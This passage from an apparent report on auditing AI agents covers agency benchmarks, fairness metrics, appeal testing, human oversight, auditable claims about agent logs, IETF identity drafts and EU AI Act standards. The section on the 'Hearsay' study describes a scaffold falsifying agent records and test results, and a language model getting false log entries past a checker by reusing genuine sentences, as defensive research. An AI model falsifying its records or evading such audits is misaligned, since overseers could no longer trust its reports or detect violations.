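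Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Newer models were not consistently better. On social boundaries, the Claude 3.5 models scored 89% to 94%, while the Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models behave.

It is also debatable whether the six behaviours measure agency. When a user explicitly asks an assistant to choose between two jobs, the benchmark rewards it for declining, but respecting people's choices arguably includes respecting their choice to ask for a decision. The tests of value manipulation use odd values, such as a strong preference for palindromes, which may have little to do with how an assistant treats a user's religion or politics. An experienced user may also prefer a quick answer based on reasonable guesses to a clarifying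 question.

Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while the typical rater's agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32. The researchers take this as support for using o3 as the judge. The low agreement among raters also suggests that people don't share a clear idea of what supports agency, which a better judge can't fix. The researchers discourage treating the benchmark as a leaderboard or a score to maximise.

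The benchmark tests single replies, whereas an agent can take away a user's choice by acting. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising web agents on sites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. Participants were frustrated when an agent picked one of several valid options without asking them. They also reported noticing fewer of the manipulative designs than when they worked alone, partly because they had to watch the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time.

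The shop could test for this with cases in which a customer is entitled to either a refund or a replacement, and count how often the agent asks which one the customer wants. It should also count unnecessary questions, because an agent that asks about everything would score perfectly on leaving choices to people but would tire them.

### Fair treatment and the chance to object

Fairness has more established metrics than the other demands, but they can give opposite verdicts on the same agent. One in CHAI's catalogue is the predictive parity ratio. For each group, the tester calculates the share of positive decisions that were correct, then divides the lowest share by the highest. Here are invented results for two groups of the shop's customers:

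| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 100 | 100 |
| Valid requests | 80 | 80 |
| Requests the agent approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approved requests that were valid | 76 | 38 |
| Share of approvals that were correct | 95% | 95% |
| Share of valid requests refused | 5% | 52.5% |

The ratio is a perfect 1.0, even though the agent refused more than half of Group B's valid requests. Demographic parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, would reveal the problem here (80% against 40%), but it would also flag a fair agent if one group submitted more invalid requests. Amugongo and colleagues note that choices like these involve value judgments that technical optimisation can't resolve.

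Another approach tests whether a decision would change if only a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, were different. In an example that CHAI cites, a decision policy labelled "Unaware" scored 0.446 for unfairness, slightly worse than the 0.407 of a "Full" policy. "Unaware" normally means that a system doesn't use the protected attribute, but leaving it out may not help if the system can infer much the same information from other data, such as an address. The shop could run a simple version of this test by submitting identical complaints under names that suggest different backgrounds.

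Contestability is the one demand with no direct metric. De Santis and Esposito use explainability coverage as a proxy, but it doesn't measure whether anyone has a way to record an objection. Amugongo and colleagues point out that an explanation can satisfy a regulator and still be unintelligible to the people affected, so it may not even help them object.

A better test would track what happens to an objection. The shop could have testers appeal 40 refusals that it knows to be wrong, then measure how many it reverses and how quickly. The test should also include some correct refusals, because otherwise a shop that granted every appeal would get a perfect score. The shop would also need to know how many wrongly refused customers find and use the appeal form. If one in five of them appeals and the shop reverses 75% of the wrong refusals appealed, it corrects 15% of its mistakes.

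### Oversight as protection or as a way to shift blame

Some critics regard human oversight as mostly a formality. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms in 2022 and argued that low-level oversight mainly creates compliance on paper. When something goes wrong, the organisation can blame the person who clicked "confirm". An organisation has a motive to appoint such a person if the law requires human oversight, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems.

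The evidence largely supports the critics when approvals are frequent and routine. A person who has already answered 50 prompts and catches 5% of dangerous commands offers little protection, but can still be blamed for missing the other 95%.

The case for keeping people involved is stronger where they make fewer decisions and have more information. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch dangerous ones, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. To settle this, Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flawed proposals and counting how many of them people override. Until someone publishes such results, the claim that well-placed oversight works is plausible but largely unproven. Dissanayake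 and colleagues show that people readily deal with a fault once a failed check has revealed it, so oversight may work better when automated checks help people locate faults.

Measurement also makes it harder to shift blame. Once the shop knows from testing that its approver misses 60% of improper requests, it cannot plausibly blame the next miss on one employee's carelessness. It could send the approver fewer requests and attach better evidence to each, or have the payment tool reject refunds that don't match an order, and then plant new test cases to see whether the miss rate has fallen.

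## What makes a claim about an agent checkable

Test results show how an agent behaved under test conditions, but a customer or business partner is more likely to hear a claim about real use, such as "staff approve every refund above $100". In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines what makes such a claim checkable. Whether anyone can check it depends largely on how it is worded and who keeps the records.

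### The parts of an auditable claim

Zhao calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it, and the decision rule. The records need named writers, and the auditor must be able to obtain them. "Our agent is safe" fails on every count. The shop could make its claim about refunds auditable like this:

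| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Refund policy, version 4: before paying more than $100 on an order, the agent needs a staff member's approval of that order and amount |
| Actions and period | All refunds paid in March, added up by order |
| Records and writers | Trace (the agent); approvals (the staff login system); payments (the payment company) |
| Decision rule | One unapproved payment contradicts the claim; only a full match between payments and approvals supports it |

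Adding up refunds by order catches an agent that exceeds the refund limit by paying $180 as two refunds of $90. If the shop could choose how to count refunds after seeing the records, it could count each one separately and report no violations.

The definition adapts a method from accounting. In an assurance engagement, a practitioner checks an organisation's statement against set criteria. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, the practitioner first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence can be obtained. Zhao leaves out other parts of the method, including sampling, auditor independence and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters).

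### What a record has to contain

Zhao's definition extends an earlier framework for judging single actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) lists five questions that an auditor must be able to answer from the record.

| Dimension | Question | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of required fields present for each |
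| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the record, including retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain from user to tool |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Four levels: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained, signed |

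An append-only log accepts new entries but no deletions. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains a hash of the one before it, which is a short fingerprint computed from that entry's data. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. A digital signature lets an outsider verify who vouched for the entries.

Suppose the shop's log contains 98 of March's 100 refunds and records the order number, amount and time of payment for each, but not the time of the identity check. Action coverage is 98%. If those are the four required fields, the log scores 75% on the second metric because it has three of them. But the auditor can't tell, for any refund, whether the identity check came before the payment. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant steps records, the policy is undecidable, however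 many events the log contains. They admit the result isn't deep, but it is a good reason for a company to design its logs around its policies.

Missing context can matter as much as a missing field. In one example, an agent sends an email after a person approves it, but the log leaves out that a policy check blocked the first version and that the agent rewrote the email before trying again. Without those steps in the log, an auditor can't tell whether the approval was routine or a way around the policy.

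Nian and colleagues let each organisation set its own thresholds, and a system counts as auditable if it meets them all. This works poorly for a claim about "every" refund. The shop's log would meet a 98% threshold for action coverage, even though the two missing refunds could be the ones that went to strangers. Zhao therefore requires separate evidence that the records cover every action.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

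Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action and that every action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The shop's claim is that every refund above $100 had approval. If it paid 1,000 such refunds in March, one payment without approval contradicts the claim, but 999 approved payments do not support it if the last one is unaccounted for, because the claim covers every refund. A claim that at least 99% of the refunds had approval would need a different decision rule. If the records showed 985 approved, 5 unapproved and 10 unresolved refunds, the true share would be between 98.5% and 99.5%, so the records could not settle that claim either.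 Evidence that five of the unresolved refunds had approval would be enough to support it.

An undecidable verdict may benefit an operator with something to hide, because losing a log can prevent auditors from contradicting the operator's claim. Zhao recommends that auditors report the loss as a separate record-keeping failure, but does not settle who should bear the uncertainty. A buyer could settle this in the contract by counting an undecidable claim as failed whenever the seller was responsible for the missing record.

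### The case of the external emails

Zhao illustrates the method with a hypothetical case in which a firm's agent may read one folder of documents, summarise it and email documents. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

The firm's policy, P-7 version 3, requires every email with an attachment to fall within a grant, which is a permission from the firm's authorisation server that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, though one approval can cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditable claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address in March complied with P-7. This claim is weaker than the firm's original statement. It would not cover an email with no attachment in which the agent had pasted a confidential contract into the body.

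Three records are relevant to the claim: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email must pass through. Zhao considers five states of the evidence, labelled A to E.

In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows an approval step, and it also shows that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves only one outside lawyer. The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration contains no record of what the agent sent. The other states each add an email:

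| State | Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | tx-19 | Reference to a grant | A user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11 | Delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and attachment | Met the policy |
| C | tx-23 | Confirmation in the chat interface, no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery to an outside address | Broke the policy |
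| D | tx-31 | No grant, and no identifier to link it to other logs | Lost for that hour | Delivery | Undecidable |
| E | A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the March claim. The log contains a confirmation under the user's account, but the agent's own interface recorded it, and the policy requires a grant. The records do not show what the user understood or intended, or who is legally responsible.

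Neither tx-23 nor tx-31 has a grant on file. The findings differ because the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have approved tx-23, while a storage migration destroyed the entries for the hour of tx-31. The approval period for tx-23 may be long, since P-7 allows approval in advance. If the lost hour had come before tx-23, the missing entries might have included a grant for that email, and the contradiction would no longer hold.

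In State E, the agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification but lists three emails, while the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao suggests that the gateway record which program sent each email. The gateway could also check for a grant before delivery, which would have stopped tx-23.

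Zhao has not tested the method on real records, so nobody knows how often ordinary claims would be undecidable. The proposed test is to plant violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole logs, and count the wrong verdicts.

### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Agents often write the only record of their own actions and approvals. Zhao derives three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can call a claim supported. The proofs make these assumptions:

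- The agent and the team that runs it write their own records. They may leave out actions but never invent any.
- Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, accurately record what passes through them, and the agent's team can't alter those records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.

The main argument compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails a and b, each with a valid grant. In the second, it also sends email c without a grant and omits that email from its log. Both histories produce the same log, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable".

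All three conditions follow from this argument:

1. Coverage. Something other than the agent's own log must be able to reveal an unrecorded violation. If the agent could have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no auditor can support the claim.
2. Authorisation tied to the exact action. An independent record must show that a person approved this action with these details. If the shop's approval log contains only "refund on order 1182", it looks the same whether the manager approved $180 or approved $120 and the agent paid $180.
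3. Completeness as well as integrity. Signatures and hash chains protect the entries that a log contains. Email c has no entry, so every signature is still valid. Another party could hold a copy of the latest hash, which would expose later edits but not this omission.

Meeting these conditions may still not be enough, for example if the agent can send email without going through the gateway.

The assumption that nobody invents entries favours the agent's team. Without it, claims would only be harder to support, so the impossibility results would still hold. The assumption of independence is more likely to fail. In the email case, the two supposedly independent logs come from the identity team and the IT department, which both belong to the firm making the claim. These logs may be enough for a manager checking on the team that runs the agent, but a client who distrusts the whole firm needs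 a record from outside it, such as one from the recipient's mail server. For the refund agent, the payment company's ledger would work.

### How well a second record works

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that only the scaffold writes the record in every one. They then modified one scaffold to falsify its record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. A hash chain over the record verified in all 28 runs.

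Records can also be incomplete by accident. When a model requested several tool calls in one reply, the unmodified SWE-agent scaffold rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar kind of rejection occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one model. An auditor who counts attempted violations in such traces would miss any in the rejected replies.

Careful reading is a poor remedy. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, then asked language models and people whether anyone had tampered with the records.

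| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on more than the agent's own words. This is a problem for LLM judges that grade traces, since a judge may take the agent's account of a check as proof that the check took place.

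The researchers add a second record, written outside the scaffold, of everything that passes between the scaffold and the model, every process started and every file changed. Software compares the two records in both directions to find missing events and entries for events that never happened. On 84 runs, with comparison rules fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered records. It also found SWE-agent's dropped calls. Good rules take some work, though. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, the exemptions chosen beforehand left 37 false alarms, and adding more exemptions later reduced this to one.

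Dai and colleagues then gave a language model the rules and asked it to get false entries past the check. Newly written text never worked, but all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded. After the researchers changed one line of the software, the check caught all 50 further attempts.

A second record of the model's messages can contain the same false result as the first. In one experiment, the scaffold changed a software test's result from fail to pass before the model saw it, so the false result entered both records. The process log exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, because it contained the test program's own exit code.

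The agent's operator might also falsify the second record, so the researchers retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched. The tests used coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer runs and other kinds of work may cause difficulties that did not appear in these tests.

### Common claims and what settles them

Zhao applies the method to six claims that companies often make.

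| Claim | What would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Run records with the documented versions of the model, tools and controls | The controls, if the documents describe only the model |
| "Every external action is logged" | A match in both directions between the agent's log and an independent record | Actions that bypassed every recorded route |
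| "A person approves every external transmission" | A valid, approved grant for each action and its details | What the approver understood |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force, applied to the records for the previous two claims | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures checked with another party's help, plus an independent record | Proof that nobody could tamper with the log; events that no second record covers |
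| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" | A named version, a trivial baseline for comparison and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

A firm can easily overstate its logging by claiming that "every action is logged." An auditor can compare the agent's log with the mail gateway's, but an email sent from a webmail account in the agent's browser might appear in neither. The firm could safely claim only that the agent's log contains every email that passed through the gateway.

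Whether an auditor can check the claim "the agent follows policy P" depends on the rules in P. The auditor can determine from records whether an approval came before a payment, but a person or an LLM must judge compliance with a rule about meaning, so that verdict is only as reliable as the judge.

A similar claim is that an agent does only what its published description covers. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, a tool for testing this. For an agent that reports current weather, AgentTrust generates ordinary requests, unrelated requests and near misses, such as asking how much snow Boston got last winter. It then checks both the agent's replies and its tool calls. An agent may refuse a request after using a tool it never declared, and it would still score well on a test of the reply alone. However, AgentTrust takes the tool calls from a trace, so it could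 miss the violation if the scaffold leaves calls out of that trace.

The claim "Our evaluation shows it is safe" needs the most rewriting, because "safe" must first be replaced with something the evaluation measured. Zhao uses CatchBench, a benchmark Zhao helped create, which tests methods for detecting agents with more permissions than their task needs. It covers 1,187 configurations from six sources. Five rules based on security guidance got an F1 score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score.

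The score looks less impressive next to the 0.601 achieved by a rule that flags every configuration. That rule's F1 score is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of configurations with excessive permissions. Its scores ranged from 0.154 to 0.763 across the six sources, which implies that the share ranged from 8% to 62%. The five security rules did better than flagging everything on four sources and slightly worse on two. On one source, a rule that looked only at the order of the declarations scored 1.000, so a high score there reflects how the data was assembled. A buyer who is shown an evaluation should therefore ask for the results on each source, alongside those of a trivial baseline.

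### What the current drafts require

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on identity and permissions for agents. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), who work for companies such as OpenAI, AWS and Okta, apply existing login and permission standards to agents. They call the result an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). An IETF working group later adopted the text and replaced it with its own draft, which is still in progress and creates no legal duty.

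The draft requires each agent to have a unique identifier and credentials that expire, and the language model must not have access to those credentials. Under the draft, a confirmation in a chat window counts as authorisation only if the agent ties it to a verifiable grant from the authorisation server, so the confirmation of tx-23 does not count.

The logging requirements are weaker. Every log entry must include the agent, the user it acts for, the tool, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related entries. It must also include any risk assessment that influenced the decision and any later withdrawal of permission. But the draft doesn't require the details of the action, such as an email's recipient. The refund agent could therefore comply with an entry that amounts to "refund, allowed", and the auditor couldn't tell whether the agent had kept to the $100 limit.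 The log must be tamper-evident, but the draft doesn't require a second record to check for missing entries. The draft also leaves each organisation to set its own compliance criteria.

Individuals have submitted drafts to the IETF to fill such gaps. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a signed record tied to the exact request sent after authorisation, including any recipient or amount in it. Another individual draft requires that omissions be detectable and that outsiders be able to verify the evidence without the operator's cooperation. *AIVS* (2026) packages a log in a single file that anyone can verify offline, but by Zhao's argument a file written by the operator can't prove that nothing is missing from it.

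*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) argues that the main evidence should be a certificate produced when the system decides on an action, rather than an audit assembled afterwards. This would help most if tools rejected every request that lacked a certificate. If they accepted some, an auditor would still have to look for actions that left no record.

The security organisation OWASP (2025) published a list of the ten most critical risks for agents, with contributions from more than 100 experts. One entry is tool misuse, for which OWASP cites an incident with Amazon's assistant Amazon Q. Another is identity and privilege abuse, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials or access. According to Zhao, OWASP asks in the tool misuse entry for the action details that the AIMS draft leaves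 out of its minimum. But neither OWASP's list nor the EU AI Act's logging duty specifies which records would show whether a particular claim is true.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the usual way of connecting agents to tools and data, has a similar gap. Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* explains that the July 2026 release lets a company decide centrally which agents may use which systems, through the same identity services that manage its employees' accounts. The protocol still has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. A company can use it to stop the refund agent from reaching the payroll database, but must set up its own way for each tool to record what the agent did. If the payment tool and the order database use different identifiers for the same conversation, the auditor may be unable to match their logs.

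IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by a co-author of the AIMS draft, argues that the field has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, because the necessary identity standards already exist. This is convincing for identity and permissions but less so for audit evidence, because the AIMS draft does not require the action details and MCP has no logging standard.

### The costs of full logging

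Storage and computing time are the smaller burdens. Dai and colleagues' second record has to be at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checks. In their study it was 2.78 times as large, because two scaffolds rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Nian and colleagues report that checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which a customer waiting for a refund would not notice.

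Privacy is harder to protect, because the details that make a claim checkable, such as names, recipients and amounts, are often sensitive. A second record can also leak them, and if another company keeps it, that company may learn who the shop's customers are. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a hash or identifier of an access token instead of the token itself, since anyone who steals the token from a log may be able to use it.

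Hashes can also protect the confidentiality of documents. In the email case, the gateway can show that it delivered the approved attachment without the auditor having to read it. This works less well for short, predictable data. There are only 100,000 possible refund amounts up to $1,000, so anyone with an ordinary hash of the amount could find the amount by trying them all. The shop would need a hash that depends on a secret key, and someone would have to keep that key safe.

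Deleting data protects customers, but it can make old claims impossible to check. If the shop deletes approval records after 90 days, it should finish its audit of March before the end of May, when the earliest March records will be deleted.

Rules about meaning require the most intrusive records. To check that an agent "discloses no identifying information", someone has to read what it wrote, so the shop must keep messages that may contain the information the rule is meant to protect. It could keep full messages from a random sample of conversations and delete the rest. Finding no disclosures in a sample of 300 would support a claim that fewer than 1% of conversations contain one, but not that the agent never discloses identifying information.

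## What European law requires, and when a changed agent must be assessed again

Most of the tests and records described so far are voluntary. The EU AI Act will make testing and record-keeping compulsory for some agents, but the company that builds the agent will set nearly all the pass marks. After every update, the company must decide whether the agent has changed enough to need a new assessment.

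### How the Act applies to agents

Nannini and colleagues show clause by clause that agents fall under the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition covers "varying levels of autonomy", which includes agents ranging from those that ask before every step to those that never ask. It allows for systems that adapt after deployment, as an agent does when it accumulates memories. It also covers outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", such as a refund or an email.

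The strictest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. One route into this class is through products. An AI system that serves as a safety component of a lift or a medical device, for example, can be high-risk. The other route is Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring and border control. Two agents with the same model and nearly the same software can therefore have very different duties:

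| | Customer-service agent | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Typical actions | Looks up orders, pays refunds, opens tickets | Screens CVs, ranks candidates, drafts rejections |
| Class | Usually not high-risk | High-risk (Annex III, point 4(a)) |
| Main duties under the Act | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | All duties for high-risk systems |
| Data protection law | Rules on personal data in queries and orders | The same, plus limits on fully automated decisions |
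| Main duties apply from | August 2026 | December 2027 |

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal duties depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An accounting agent that pays invoices is not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. Borderline cases will depend partly on guidelines that the Commission has so far published only as a draft. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), the draft also covers human oversight and complex or interconnected systems.

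A company can also take on these duties by accident. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys a general office assistant and has it rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. In such cases, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, requires the original maker to supply technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The maker is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A single clause in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer with all the duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

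### Duties with a number and duties without one

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the high-risk system, and Article 17 sets one for the provider's organisation. Few of these requirements include numbers, and some of those numbers come from neighbouring articles.

| Article | What the provider must ensure | Standard in words | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management throughout the system's life | Remaining risk is "acceptable" | None |
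| 10 | Good training and test data | "Sufficiently representative" | None |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Demonstrates compliance | Keep it for 10 years (Article 18) |
| 12 | Automatic logging | Suits the system's purpose | Keep logs for at least six months (Article 19) |
| 13 | Information for deployers | "Sufficiently transparent" | None |
| 14 | Human oversight | People can oversee it "effectively" | Two people must confirm a match, for remote biometric identification only |
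| 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | "Appropriate level" | None |
| 17 | Quality management system | Proportionate to the provider's size | None |

The Act specifies how long to keep a file and how many people must confirm a match, but not how often an agent may be wrong. Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand, and Article 15 requires it to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A provider of a recruitment agent could therefore choose 85% agreement with human experts as its threshold, explain why that is appropriate, and publish the result. An authority could object that 85% is too low, but it could not cite a figure in the Act to support the objection.

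An error rate that is tolerable for sorting CVs would be too high for a medical device, and a fixed number would soon be out of date. So the legislators left the technical detail to standards, most of which don't exist yet.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. For the AI Act, two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, and their joint committee JTC 21 are responsible for this work. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes*, describes the procedure. The Commission specifies which legal requirements a standard should cover, and experts from industry, academia and civil society write it. The Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the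 EU publishes its laws.

The citation creates a presumption of conformity. A system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers, so the burden of proof shifts to the authorities. For example, if an authority doubts that a recruitment agent keeps adequate logs, the provider can show that it followed the standard, and the authority then has to prove that the logging is inadequate. If no standard had been cited, the provider would have to show that its logging satisfies Article 12.

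Providers may demonstrate compliance without following the standards, but few will want the extra legal risk. A standard that demanded little would therefore weaken the law in practice. The presumption also covers only the requirements a standard addresses, so a cited logging standard would not protect a provider whose agent discriminates.

### The first standard covers the organisation

The first of these standards is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation, reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions in the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, don't match the Act's.

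CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, and relates it mainly to Article 17. The standard concerns the organisation that provides the AI system. An auditor who applies it to the maker of a recruitment agent can ask who approves a new release, how the company handles complaints and whether it has a testing procedure. A company could do well on all three and still sell an agent that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten.

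Quality management still has some value as evidence. A company with no release procedure probably can't say which version of its agent was running on a given day, and then nobody can connect a test result to the agent in use. But the standard gives no number for the agent's accuracy, its compliance with rules or the share of its errors that people catch.

In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, as far as a standard covers them. Article 17 is outside that range, so providers should check in the implementing decision which articles the citation of EN 18286 covers before they rely on it.

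### The standards still in progress

The other standards would come closer to measuring the agent itself. All of them are still in development, according to the 21 October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The table combines catalogue entries for individual drafts with the list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), issued in July by Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

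| Subject | Draft | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German edition of the draft issued in June 2026, now marked "withdrawn" |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to national members for enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general draft on the July list | Drafts on evaluating computer vision and language processing in development |
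| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

The "withdrawn" label comes from the catalogue entry for DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft. The Luxembourg list still included the draft in July, so the label doesn't show that the European work has stopped.

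A number would help most for accuracy and robustness. According to Nannini and colleagues, the second part of the "trustworthiness framework" in January 2026 was a draft on those two subjects. By July the second part covered transparency instead, and the Luxembourg list of major drafts included no general draft on accuracy or robustness.

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline for the standards, April 2025. The Parliament's researchers give the second deadline as August 2025, but a presentation published by the Council of the European Union gives it as August 2026. The later date is more plausible because the Commission revised its request in mid-2025. Only EN 18286 was ready by August 2026.

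To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a successful enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they will skip the final vote and deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. The first version, which providers will use when the high-risk duties begin, could therefore contain a known flaw. The target was the end of 2026, but the catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the logging standard.

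That draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is more specific than the Act. It requires the provider to decide how much traceability its system needs based on the harm the system could do. If the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and attribute it. For example, an applicant might learn only after a year that a recruitment agent had rejected everyone over 50. A provider that kept logs for only the legal minimum of six months would no longer have them. However, the provider decides whether a lost job counts as irreversible harm.

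It is uncertain how well the standards will suit agents. Nannini and colleagues expect the cybersecurity standard to cover where a system enforces its permissions, which for a refund agent means in the payment tool rather than in the model's instructions. But they note that OWASP's list of risks for agents came out too late for the working draft they examined. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

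Outsiders have had few chances to check the draft standards. Most were confidential in early 2026, and DIN charges at least €173.40 for the risk management draft. In November, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations develop them (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

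### New dates for high-risk systems

The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. For the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. According to the preamble, the European Union postponed the duties because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than the legislators expected.

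The postponement gives a recruitment agent another year to comply, although such an agent can do people more harm than the shop's refund agent, which already has to comply with its main duty under the Act.

If a provider puts a recruitment agent on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the agent undergoes "significant changes" in its design. Agents intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Agents for private employers have no such deadline, so one released in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years if nobody changes its design significantly. Its provider would have a strong incentive to describe every update as minor.

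### Who carries out the assessment

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and may then sell the agent. No outsider has to examine the agent before it is sold, although an authority can investigate later.

Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Among the Annex III uses, the Digital Omnibus lists only biometric systems for assessment by notified bodies. A provider of such a system can avoid using one only by applying harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, in full. For AI in regulated products, the law on that product determines whether an outside body is needed. Some product laws let manufacturers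 that follow harmonised standards do without one. For a high-risk AI product, a manufacturer can now use this exemption only if it also follows standards or specifications covering all the Act's requirements on the system. Because standards are missing, a provider or manufacturer may need an outside body where it could otherwise have done the assessment itself.

Who supervises an agent after it is sold depends on whether the same company made the agent and its underlying model. The Commission's AI Office supervises a recruitment agent if its developer also made the general-purpose model it is built on. If a start-up builds the same kind of agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises it. Two similar agents could therefore have different supervisors, each of which would have to judge for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

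### When a change calls for a new assessment

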